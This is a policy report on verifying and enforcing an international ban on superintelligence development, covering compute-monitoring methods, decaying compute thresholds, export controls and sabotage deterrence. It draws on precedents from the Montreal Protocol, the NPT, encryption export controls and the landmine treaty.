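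Ansari sorted 20 methods by how close they are to use. The table combines some of those ratings with newer designs and prototypes.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Whether declared chips are present | Usable now |
| Cloud companies' usage records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Usable now, one company at a time |
| A site's electricity use | Roughly how much computing it does | Usable now for rough estimates |
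| Chip registers and remote location checks | Where each chip is | Needs engineering, but no new science |
| Power sensors on single chips | Whether a chip is training a model | Prototypes in 2026 |
| A device that records a cluster's network traffic | What data enters and leaves | Outline design in 2026 |
| Meters and locks inside chips | How much computing a chip has done, with a way to stop it | Needs years of research |
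| Shared digital keys that several governments must use to start a training run | That all of them approved it | Speculative |

Location checks are among the cheapest ways to verify compliance. A trusted computer sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such computers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

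Power sensors have improved quickly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. From five-second recordings, their system classified the chip as training a model, running one or doing something else with 97% accuracy, even on models it had not seen before.

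A 3% error rate is impressive for one chip, but in a data centre with 10,000 chips it would mean that about 300 were mislabelled at any moment. Repeated readings would help only if the errors were random, and some kinds of permitted work might look like training every time.

Other work can look like AI training in power readings for a whole site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three detection methods on five kinds of non-training work with a similar rhythm to training. All three methods wrongly classified each kind as training at least 97% of the time. An alarm could therefore justify a closer look, but it wouldn't prove a violation.

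Checking compliance is easier if operators first declare their work, because inspectors then have to test only one specific claim. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tries this using the electric current that an H200 GPU draws.

Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. If an operator misreports 5% of its jobs and inspectors rerun 60 chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance of catching at least one false report (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). They would need computers that both sides trust and a way to account for small differences between runs of the same AI job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out ways to control that variation, and argues that researchers still know too little about how to combine verification methods so that they cover each other's weaknesses.

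*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would record all the traffic in and out of a cluster so that inspectors could check it later. Like the power sensors, it would work only on chips that inspectors can reach. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey from MIRI, treats finding chips as a separate problem from checking what known chips are doing. Most of the new devices help inspectors check known chips but do little to help them find others.

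Meters inside the chips could eventually replace many of the inspectors. Ansari cites an estimate, from a 2024 study by Onni Aarne and others, that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. If work had started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper came out, the meters would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Scher and colleagues use the same study, but hope that adding devices to existing chips would take only one or two years once governments know where the chips are. They expect better security to take two to five years to develop, and weaker versions to be possible within months.

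Ansari warns that these methods may arrive too late, because they depend on a few companies making nearly all the chips. If China or others build independent supply chains first, nobody will be able to require a meter in every new chip.

In late November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers led by Sabrina Shih and Song Yuxin published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper on what the two countries could verify jointly and where the limits lie. Agreement among researchers, however, does not mean that their governments are close to agreeing.

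### Why a fixed threshold decays

A fixed compute limit becomes looser as training methods improve. Suppose methods become three times as efficient each year. After four years, a developer would need 1/81 (1/3⁴) as much compute to train an equally capable model. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then have to fall to about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP to keep forbidding models of the same capability.

If methods improve by a factor of r each year, the limit after t years has to be 10²⁴ ÷ rᵗ. This limit depends heavily on r, and researchers disagree about the value of r.

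Scher and colleagues also use a factor of three, from a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that study's estimate as the compute needed halving every 8.4 months, or falling by a factor of about 2.7 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a newer estimate, that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability* also reports that the cost of running open-weight models falls by a factor of 3.22 a year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

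| Gain each year | What it measures | Limit needed after 2 years | Limit needed after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 times | Training, 2012 to 2023 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²² |
| 3 times | The example above | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²² |
| 3.22 times | Running open-weight models | 9.6 × 10²² | 9.3 × 10²¹ |
| 6 times | Training, 2025 estimate | 2.8 × 10²² | 7.7 × 10²⁰ |

Even the single estimate of 3.22 has a wide 90% interval, from 1.54 to 6.75. At the low end, the limit after four years would be 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and at the high end about 5 × 10²⁰, more than 350 times lower. Governments therefore couldn't safely agree on a schedule of cuts in advance. They would have to keep measuring progress and lower the limit as they went.

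The minimum size of cluster that inspectors need to watch shrinks as methods become more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a threshold of 16 H100s falls to about a fifth of one H100 after four years. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the rule would then cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

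Assuming a steady yearly rate of progress may also be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for 72% of the measured gains at the scale of compute used in 2023. The gains were much smaller for small models. This could help a ban that keeps training small, but the experiments used far less compute than the draft would allow, so they don't show how fast a limit of 10²⁴ would weaken. Sudden jumps also make inspectors' work harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which would have made a limit of 10²⁴ about seven times too high with little warning.

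In response, the draft would let the head of the technical body lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. The research ban is supposed to slow the decay itself. If it cut the yearly gain from 3 times to 1.7 times, a limit of 10²⁴ would not need lowering to 10²² for almost nine years, instead of just over four. The ban could therefore be useful even if some researchers broke it, as long as they progressed more slowly alone than they would have in public.

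### The main gaps

Hidden chips are the most obvious gap in verification. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under 12 days, and they aren't sure intelligence agencies could find a site of that size. But the same site would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the scale of the largest recent training runs. Staff might reveal the project in that time, and even secret government projects usually buy their chips from companies that keep sales records. This defence weakens as training methods improve, and a government that expected an agreement could set chips aside before the counting began.

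Developers could also spread training over many sites. This used to be impractical because chips must constantly exchange updates during training, which requires very fast connections. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, or weights, across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Nobody knows whether this method can keep up with frontier training. The draft counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster wherever they are, but this rule helps only if someone notices that the chips are connected. The draft also restricts research that would make this kind of training easier.

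Gains made after the initial training are harder to limit because they can take little compute. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that is less than 10²³, so the draft would permit it, though any run above 10²² would need approval and could use only listed methods. The draft doesn't count better prompts or extra computing time while a model works on an answer. The technical body would test for such improvements and could tighten the other limits in response, but it couldn't undo improvements people had already discovered.

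Some research needs hardly any compute. A few people with ordinary computers might find a much more efficient algorithm, or an approach to AI that doesn't rely on deep learning. Scher and colleagues admit that inspectors could miss a group that small. They expect most researchers to obey the law, and think that cutting off funding, publication and jobs would discourage many of the rest. A small group would also still need chips to turn its idea into a powerful system, unless the discovery removed the need for large numbers of them.

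## Rewards, penalties and supply controls

Catching a violator is only useful if governments can then act on it. Syria kept using gas after inspectors first reported gaps in its declaration. To give countries a reason to obey a ban, governments can reward them for joining, punish violators, and keep the necessary materials from countries that refuse to join. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals did all three, and its parties later had to deal with a serious violation.

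### Paying countries to join and shutting out the rest

When governments signed the protocol in 1987, rich countries used most of the world's CFCs. China and India expected millions more households to buy fridges and saw little reason to pay for damage that others had done. Both stayed out at first, even though the treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to cover the extra cost of switching from CFCs, such as the price of new equipment for a fridge factory. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

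The fund was cheap for what it achieved. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that donors had pledged $5.14 billion by 2025 and that $3.90 billion had reached projects, a little over $110 million a year. IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023) counts 144 developing countries that received help. Seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries run the fund, so donors can't simply outvote the countries they pay.

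Countries that stayed out of the treaty faced a trade ban. From 1 January 1990, UNEP's *Article 4* required every party to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-parties. Other parts of the article banned exports to non-parties and covered products that contained the chemicals. The import ban also stopped companies from moving a CFC factory to a country outside the treaty and selling the output back.

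A treaty's ban on trade with non-members hurts them more as more countries join. If a country outside the treaty exports a million fridges a year, it loses 200,000 sales when members buy 20% of them, and 900,000 when members buy 90%. South Korea was expanding its own CFC production and exported a lot of manufactured goods. It joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992, probably in part to protect those exports.

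Nobody can say how much the fund and the trade ban each contributed to the treaty's success, because they started at almost the same time and substitutes were arriving too. But they suited different countries, since the fund helped those that couldn't afford to switch and the trade ban put pressure on the rest.

A similar fund for AI could work for countries with no leading developer, which might otherwise host companies escaping a ban. These countries would probably want access to permitted AI more than cash. It would be much harder to pay the United States and China to join a ban. Four American companies planned to invest roughly $740 billion in 2026, about 190 times what the Montreal fund has paid out in its history.

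Sanders has proposed a trade rule that resembles Montreal's. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in March, would halt construction of AI data centres until Congress passed new safeguards. It would also ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. The conditions include union jobs, electricity bills and an end to subsidies for data centres as well as safety, so an ally that had banned superintelligence outright might still lose its supply of chips. Montreal's rule was easier to satisfy, because a country only had to join the treaty and keep to its limits on the chemicals.

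### How scientists caught the makers of CFC-11

By 2010 the treaty had ended nearly all legal production of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used in insulating foam. Old foam still leaks the gas. Natural processes destroy about 2% of what is in the air each year, so scientists who measure the total can work out how much is entering the air.

In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in Nature that the decline in CFC-11 had slowed by about half since 2012. Leaks from old buildings and fridges couldn't plausibly explain the change, so somebody was almost certainly making the chemical again.

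| Period | Estimated world emissions of CFC-11, tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| 2002–2012 average | 54,000 |
| 2014–2016 average | 67,000 |
| 2018 | 70,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 |

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam companies. Eighteen of them, in ten provinces, admitted to using CFC-11, mainly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues traced the gas using readings from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan. They found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. Few stations were close enough to detect other sources, so the rest could have come from elsewhere in China or from other countries.

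China's government at first questioned the scale of the problem, but then raided factories, tightened inspections and prosecuted offenders. By 2019, eastern China's emissions had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes a year from their 2014–2017 average, and the world total was back to roughly its earlier level.

The violation lasted at least five years before anyone noticed, then mostly stopped within about two. In 1999 China had agreed to close its CFC factories in return for $150 million from the Montreal fund. The payments closed the declared factories but couldn't stop small producers from starting up again once it became profitable.

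This case is encouraging, but AI lacks two of the things that made enforcement work. CFC-11 spreads through the atmosphere, so scientists could detect it from Hawaii without entering China. A secret training run uses electricity and gives off heat, but it leaves no such trace in the atmosphere. Beijing also had little to gain from protecting some foam makers, whereas a government wouldn't send police to shut down its own superintelligence project.

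### The nuclear bargain

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised never to get them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they could share in civilian nuclear technology, and the five states that already had the bomb promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty now has 191 parties.

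India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main exporting countries agreed on common limits to what they would sell, which made secret programmes slower and more expensive.

At first inspectors concentrated on sites that states had declared. Iraq exploited this in the 1980s by running a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the IAEA drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but states can choose whether to accept it.

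North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. When inspectors compared samples with its declaration in 1992, they found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had admitted. It refused further access and gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the notice a day before the withdrawal took effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two civilian reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006.

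A state can leave the NPT on three months' notice, and no rule makes it first give up what it built as a member. North Korea left with thousands of used fuel rods that held plutonium. Years of United Nations sanctions haven't made it disarm, partly because China, its main trading partner, has been unwilling to let North Korea's economy collapse.

### What followed the strikes on Iran

Iran stayed in the NPT but hid enrichment work until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. A 2015 agreement capped its enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. Inspectors reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but President Trump withdrew in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran then gradually broke the limits. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

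On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations on inspections. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. American estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to about two years. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July, and in September the United Nations sanctions that had been lifted under the 2015 deal returned. In November the agency still couldn't verify where the enriched uranium was.

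*If Anyone Builds It* cites the American strike as a precedent for enforcing a ban on superintelligence. It is a precedent for using force, but its results were poor. Although the strikes wrecked buildings and equipment, they also caused inspectors to lose track of the material that mattered most. This problem would be worse with AI, because a state could copy a model's weights to another site before an attack.

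The two cases also show how easily rewards can fail. North Korea took the fuel oil and secretly pursued uranium enrichment. Iran kept to the 2015 limits and lost its sanctions relief anyway after a new American president took office. A state considering a ban on AI might reasonably ask whether the next American president would honor a promised reward.

### Goods that anyone can copy

Denying people something they can copy is much harder. For most of the 1990s, the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Officials wanted American intelligence agencies to remain able to read foreign messages.

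American companies often sold software with strong encryption at home and a version with weaker encryption abroad. The export version of a web browser typically used 40-bit keys, of which there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 university computers. The domestic version's 128-bit keys would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long to search.

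Foreigners who wanted strong encryption could get it anyway. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. PGP's supporters also printed the program's source code in books, which Americans could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the software. A 1999 study from George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The government removed most of the restrictions in 2000.

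The controls delayed strong encryption for people who didn't seek it out, but did little to stop those who did. Many ordinary users never installed PGP, and the weak encryption allowed for export remained common for years. The controls also left security holes behind. Some web servers still supported export encryption in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could force connections to use its weak keys.

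### What open-weight models put out of reach

Open-weight AI models are about as easy to copy as PGP. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive, so no government could find every copy.

Anyone with a copy of the encryption program PGP could use it on a home computer, but a large AI model needs a lot of fast memory. A model with a terabyte of weights needs at least 13 Nvidia H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each, or seven if the weights are compressed from one byte each to half a byte. A hobbyist can't run huge numbers of copies at once, as an AI company can. A ban could therefore limit how many copies people run and how fast, even if it couldn't remove the files.

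The chip limits in current proposals would still let people run large models privately. For example, the draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves groups of up to 16 H100 chips largely unmonitored, and 16 are enough to run a trillion-weight model. That would be a serious problem if an existing model could do dangerous research on its own.

The US government has also tried to control AI model weights. A rule published in January 2025 put export controls on what the law firm Hogan Lovells described as advanced "closed-weight" models, but not on weights that developers had already published. In May 2025, the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the export category for model weights. US policy now concentrates on chips.

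A ban could still stop developers from publishing stronger models. But open-weight models keep advancing a few months behind the private frontier, so each month of negotiation adds about a month of progress to the published models, which no ban could recall. This is a strong reason to act early for anyone who thinks a ban is needed. It also means a late ban would have to rely mostly on controlling chips.

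### Prison, fines and dissolving companies

The American and British bills both contain severe penalties. The table compares Sanders and Casar's summary with ControlAI's draft of the British bill.

| | American bill | British draft |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Up to 20 years in prison | Up to life in prison |
| Companies | The "corporate death penalty" | A fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
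| Continuing offences | Not in the summary | Up to 5% of average daily turnover for each further day |
| The forbidden system | Destroyed under a new department's supervision | Forfeited and destroyed, along with the code, data and hardware |

The technology news site MeriTalk describes the corporate death penalty as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and stop doing business for good. Its power to deter is limited because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion expects to gain $500 billion if it breaks the ban and gets away with it. If p is the chance that it gets caught first, its expected gain is $500 billion × (1 − p) and its expected loss is $1 trillion × p. Dissolution deters the company only if p is above one in three. If it expects to gain $5 trillion by getting away with it, p has to be above five in six.

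The British fine could be smaller than it looks, because ControlAI's draft bases it on the turnover of the convicted "person" and does not specify that this includes the rest of a corporate group. If a court convicted only a British subsidiary with a turnover of £1.5 billion, the maximum fine would be £150 million, even if the parent company earned hundreds of billions. The draft also applies only where a substantial part of the work takes place in Britain.

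A separate bill in the U.S. Senate, which would require testing but not ban superintelligence, sets a fine of at least $1 million a day. Four companies that together invest $740 billion a year spend an average of about $500 million a day each, so they might treat a fine near the minimum as a minor running cost.

Prison is probably a better deterrent because it punishes people who would get only a small share of the profits. An engineer on a good salary has little reason to risk 20 years in prison for the shareholders' benefit. A secret project also needs many engineers, some of whom may be willing to report it. Cappelletti names current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who endorsed the American bill. The British draft would give immunity to whistleblowers who acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent a breach.

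Harsh penalties could also backfire, because a team that created a forbidden ability by accident might hide it instead of asking for help. ControlAI's draft tries to prevent this by requiring ministers to set up a self-reporting scheme for people who took the required precautions.

### American limits on China's chips

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. It designed the rules to keep China behind in AI, not to enforce a ban, but they are still the best available test of whether governments can keep AI hardware from a large country that wants it.

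The rules have changed repeatedly as companies found ways round them. In 2023 the government added more types of chipmaking equipment and extended licence requirements for it to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Another rule that year covered the foreign offices of Chinese companies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had to restate that requirement in May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

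In between, the government loosened its policy. In January 2026 it began reviewing applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). Sellers had to show, among other things, that American customers had enough supply and that buyers had safeguards on remote access.

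Remote access was the largest remaining gap. A Chinese company that couldn't import a restricted chip could rent one in Malaysia over the internet. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes:

- Exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under arms embargoes, or to their subsidiaries.
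- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, with an exception for American-owned users.
- Data centres that already serve such companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of a standard measure of processing performance. An H100 scores 15,840, so the limit is about 758 of them. At the speed MIRI's researchers assume, that many chips could reach 10²⁴ operations, the main limit in MIRI's draft agreement, in about 15 days, but would need more than four years to reach 10²⁶, the scale of the largest recent training runs. The rule therefore restricts frontier training much more than the smaller runs that a ban on superintelligence might also have to stop. It adds together data centres that work as one system, but checking which ones do will be difficult.

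Restricted chips have got past the controls. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, which is enough power for roughly a million H100s and their cooling. The figure comes from a single firm, but even a tenth of it would be far more than a secret project needs to break MIRI's limits. The firm also tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the November rule, so the rule seems to be having some effect.

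### Whether denial speeds up Chinese chipmaking

Opponents of export controls argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry, which will eventually need nothing from the United States. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in 2025 and said they had given Chinese companies the energy and government support to move faster. Nvidia wants to sell to China, so Huang has an interest in making this argument. It is still plausible, because a Chinese company that can buy the best chips has little reason to buy worse ones from Huawei.

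Supporters reply that Beijing was already trying to become self-sufficient. It set up a large state fund for chipmaking in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls. They also point out that making advanced chips depends on foreign machines, which the controls restrict too. In June 2025 a senior American export official estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia makes. Huawei's output has probably grown since.

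Both sides could be right over different periods. Denying a country chips can slow it for several years while giving it a stronger reason to catch up later. That could suit a government that only wants to win a race over the next few years, but it is less suited to a permanent ban, which would have to control Chinese chips long after China had stopped needing American ones.

The current rules also lack what made Montreal's trade ban effective, which was that a country could escape the ban by joining the treaty. China can't get unrestricted chips by agreeing to halt work on superintelligence, because Washington hasn't offered that deal. MIRI's draft would in effect offer it by letting parties buy AI chips from each other under supervision, with approval as the default. That should give China less reason to build a separate supply chain, though Beijing might want one anyway after years of changing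 American rules.

### The draft treaty's measures against outsiders

The version of MIRI's treaty published with the book would heavily penalise countries that refused to join. Parties would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines for making those chips, and would need permission to sell them any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better. Those other chips include the main processors in modern phones and laptops and many chips in cars, so a country that stayed out could struggle to import ordinary electronics.

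The draft also includes a safeguard against a withdrawal like North Korea's from the NPT. A state would have to give a year's notice before leaving and, during that year, hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. This is a sensible response to the NPT's weakness, but a government that wanted to leave to build superintelligence would refuse to comply. The other parties would then have a clear warning, but they would still have to decide how to respond.

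As a last resort, the draft permits "Protective Actions" against members and non-members, including cyberattacks on AI projects, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, states would first have to try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. An attacking state would have to publish its reasons and what would make it stop, and it couldn't use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other parties would agree not to retaliate.

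Any single party could decide that it had "credible evidence" and attack. The treaty's council would review the attack, but the draft doesn't require its approval beforehand. That allows a quick response, but it also leaves the decision to whichever government is most alarmed. A country outside the treaty hasn't agreed to these terms and could treat an attack on its data centres as an act of war. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter. The Charter describes that right as applying when an armed attack occurs, and lawyers disagree about how far it allows a state to strike first.

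### Deterrence by sabotage

Some people think rival states could restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state tried to gain a decisive lead through AI, its rivals would disable the project. They could start with spying and covert sabotage of training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. Each state would expect this, so none would try. The name copies mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed.

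The two-state game described earlier shows how this might work. A state that puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% expects to gain 4.5 by racing while its rival holds back. Suppose the rival can try to disable the project before it finishes, and the racing state loses 5 if the attempt succeeds. Racing stops being worthwhile once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds 4.5 ÷ 9.5, or about 47%. So sabotage could restrain a government that doesn't believe in the danger, which persuasion alone can't do. But if that government valued winning at 100 instead of 10, the rival would need a success rate of about 95%.

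The threat also has to be believable. A state that put the danger at 5% would expect to lose 5 by letting its rival race alone, so it shouldn't risk a war in which it expected to lose more. A state that put the danger at 20% would expect to lose 20, so its threats would be more convincing.

Sabotage is harder to rely on than nuclear retaliation. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, while an AI project might pass a dangerous threshold inside a data centre that looks no different from the day before. A rival would have to spot the danger in time and know where all the important copies of the model were. Past sabotage has mostly delayed programmes rather than ended them. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, and Iran went on to install many more. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981,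 Iraq started a larger programme in secret.

### Whether threats of force could start a war

The most serious objection to sabotage and military enforcement is that they could cause the kind of disaster they are meant to prevent. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enforcing a ban might require military action, or even war if the other side escalated. They argue that saving the human race would justify this, and that leaders should make their threats very clear in advance so nobody miscalculates. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang similarly suggest agreeing on steps of escalation and building data centres far from cities.

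Clear warnings would help if a government didn't know its rival would attack, but much less if the two disagreed about the facts. In 2003 Saddam Hussein had every reason to believe American threats, but the United States invaded over weapons that Iraq no longer had. A government could make the same mistake about a data centre, especially if it had only days to decide and the other side wouldn't let inspectors in.

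The strength of the reply depends on how likely a catastrophe is without enforcement. Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone should accept a considerable risk of war to stop it, but someone who puts the chance at 1% might think bombing a Chinese data centre was far more dangerous than the AI running inside it. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other states bombed their nuclear sites, whereas the United States and China both have them.

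## Why bans last or lapse

Rewards, inspections and threats can sustain a ban only while governments still want it. A government that changes its mind can repeal its own law or leave a treaty without cheating. Governments usually change their minds because something has changed since the ban began. A neighbour may have become more dangerous, engineers may have found a new use for the technology or a way to make it less harmful, or people may have forgotten the harm that led to the ban.

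A cheaper method can weaken a ban even if no government wants to end it. Members of the World Health Organization have agreed that only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, may keep the smallpox virus. But by 2017, researchers in Canada had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from DNA they ordered by post for about $100,000. Much the same method would probably work for smallpox, and guarding the two laboratories wouldn't stop anyone from using it elsewhere.

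Other things also help a ban last. A weapon can become so disreputable that using it embarrasses a government. Treaty bodies employ people whose job is to defend the rule. Once factories have closed, restarting them costs money, and their owners no longer lobby for the product. Some bans survive mainly because few people want what they forbid, or because people can easily live without it. CFCs, for example, made up only 3% of DuPont's sales, according to *What does it take to ban a thing?*, a forum post based on published histories.

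The landmine treaty had stigma, institutions and destroyed stockpiles on its side, and five states have still left it.

### How campaigners won the landmine treaty

An anti-personnel mine explodes when somebody steps on or touches it, and it can keep working for decades after a war ends. By the mid-1990s, talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had produced only modest limits. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts that every state had to agree, and the heaviest users of mines would not. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines wanted a ban with no exceptions.

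In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted a conference of 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa. He ended it by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. This moved the talks outside the United Nations' disarmament bodies, so no single country could block them. Canada worked closely with the campaigners and with other small and middle-sized powers.

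The United States joined the negotiations late and asked for exceptions, including one for mines in South Korea. The other governments refused, and the United States didn't sign. Russia and China didn't join either. The negotiators chose a clear rule over a weaker one that the largest military powers might have accepted.

On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. It came into force in March 1999, faster than any earlier multilateral arms treaty. Its parties promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer the mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land.

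### What the treaty changed

Global Rift reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, which held more than 55 million mines. The number of states with contaminated land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

Known deaths and injuries from mines and other leftover explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, then rose again. They reached at least 6,929 in 2025, 10% more than the year before, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary of the campaign's yearly report. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of the toll to new use, production and acquisition of mines. The five withdrawals can't explain the 2025 toll, since the first of them took effect in the last days of that year. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria,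 together half the total. Neither country has joined the treaty.

Supporters say the treaty also restrained countries that never joined. Global Rift claims that the major holdouts largely avoided using mines for years. This fits the United States, which laid almost none in Afghanistan or Iraq, but not Russia, which laid many in Chechnya. But in 2024 the United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, breaking a 32-year halt on exports (Landmine Monitor, 2025). Stigma seems to have worked best on a country that had plenty of other weapons, and even then only until an ally badly needed mines.

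### Why five states left

The five states that left are all near Russia. The dates of notice in the table come from Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025), and most of the joining dates come from Delval and Rogers's *Legality and Reality* (2025).

| State | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
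| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls the five withdrawals the largest number from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five governments cited the danger from Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia had never joined the treaty and was using mines on a huge scale. The war also changed opinions about whether mines work. In 2023, dense Russian minefields helped stop a Ukrainian counter-offensive, and a small army expecting to face a larger one could hope for the same effect.

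The threat from Russia alone doesn't explain the withdrawals, because Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty. Norway hosted the final negotiations in 1997 and was one of the first countries to ratify, while Finland and Poland waited until 2012. States that joined reluctantly may leave more easily, though Norway may also have stayed because its border with Russia is short and remote.

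The treaty's exit rule may have led the five to leave sooner. A state must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the six months end, it stays bound until the war is over. The rule stops governments from leaving during a war, when mines are most tempting, but it also gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine was already at war and couldn't leave. Instead, it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty doesn't allow. ABC News reports that the campaign's researchers found Ukraine had used mines.

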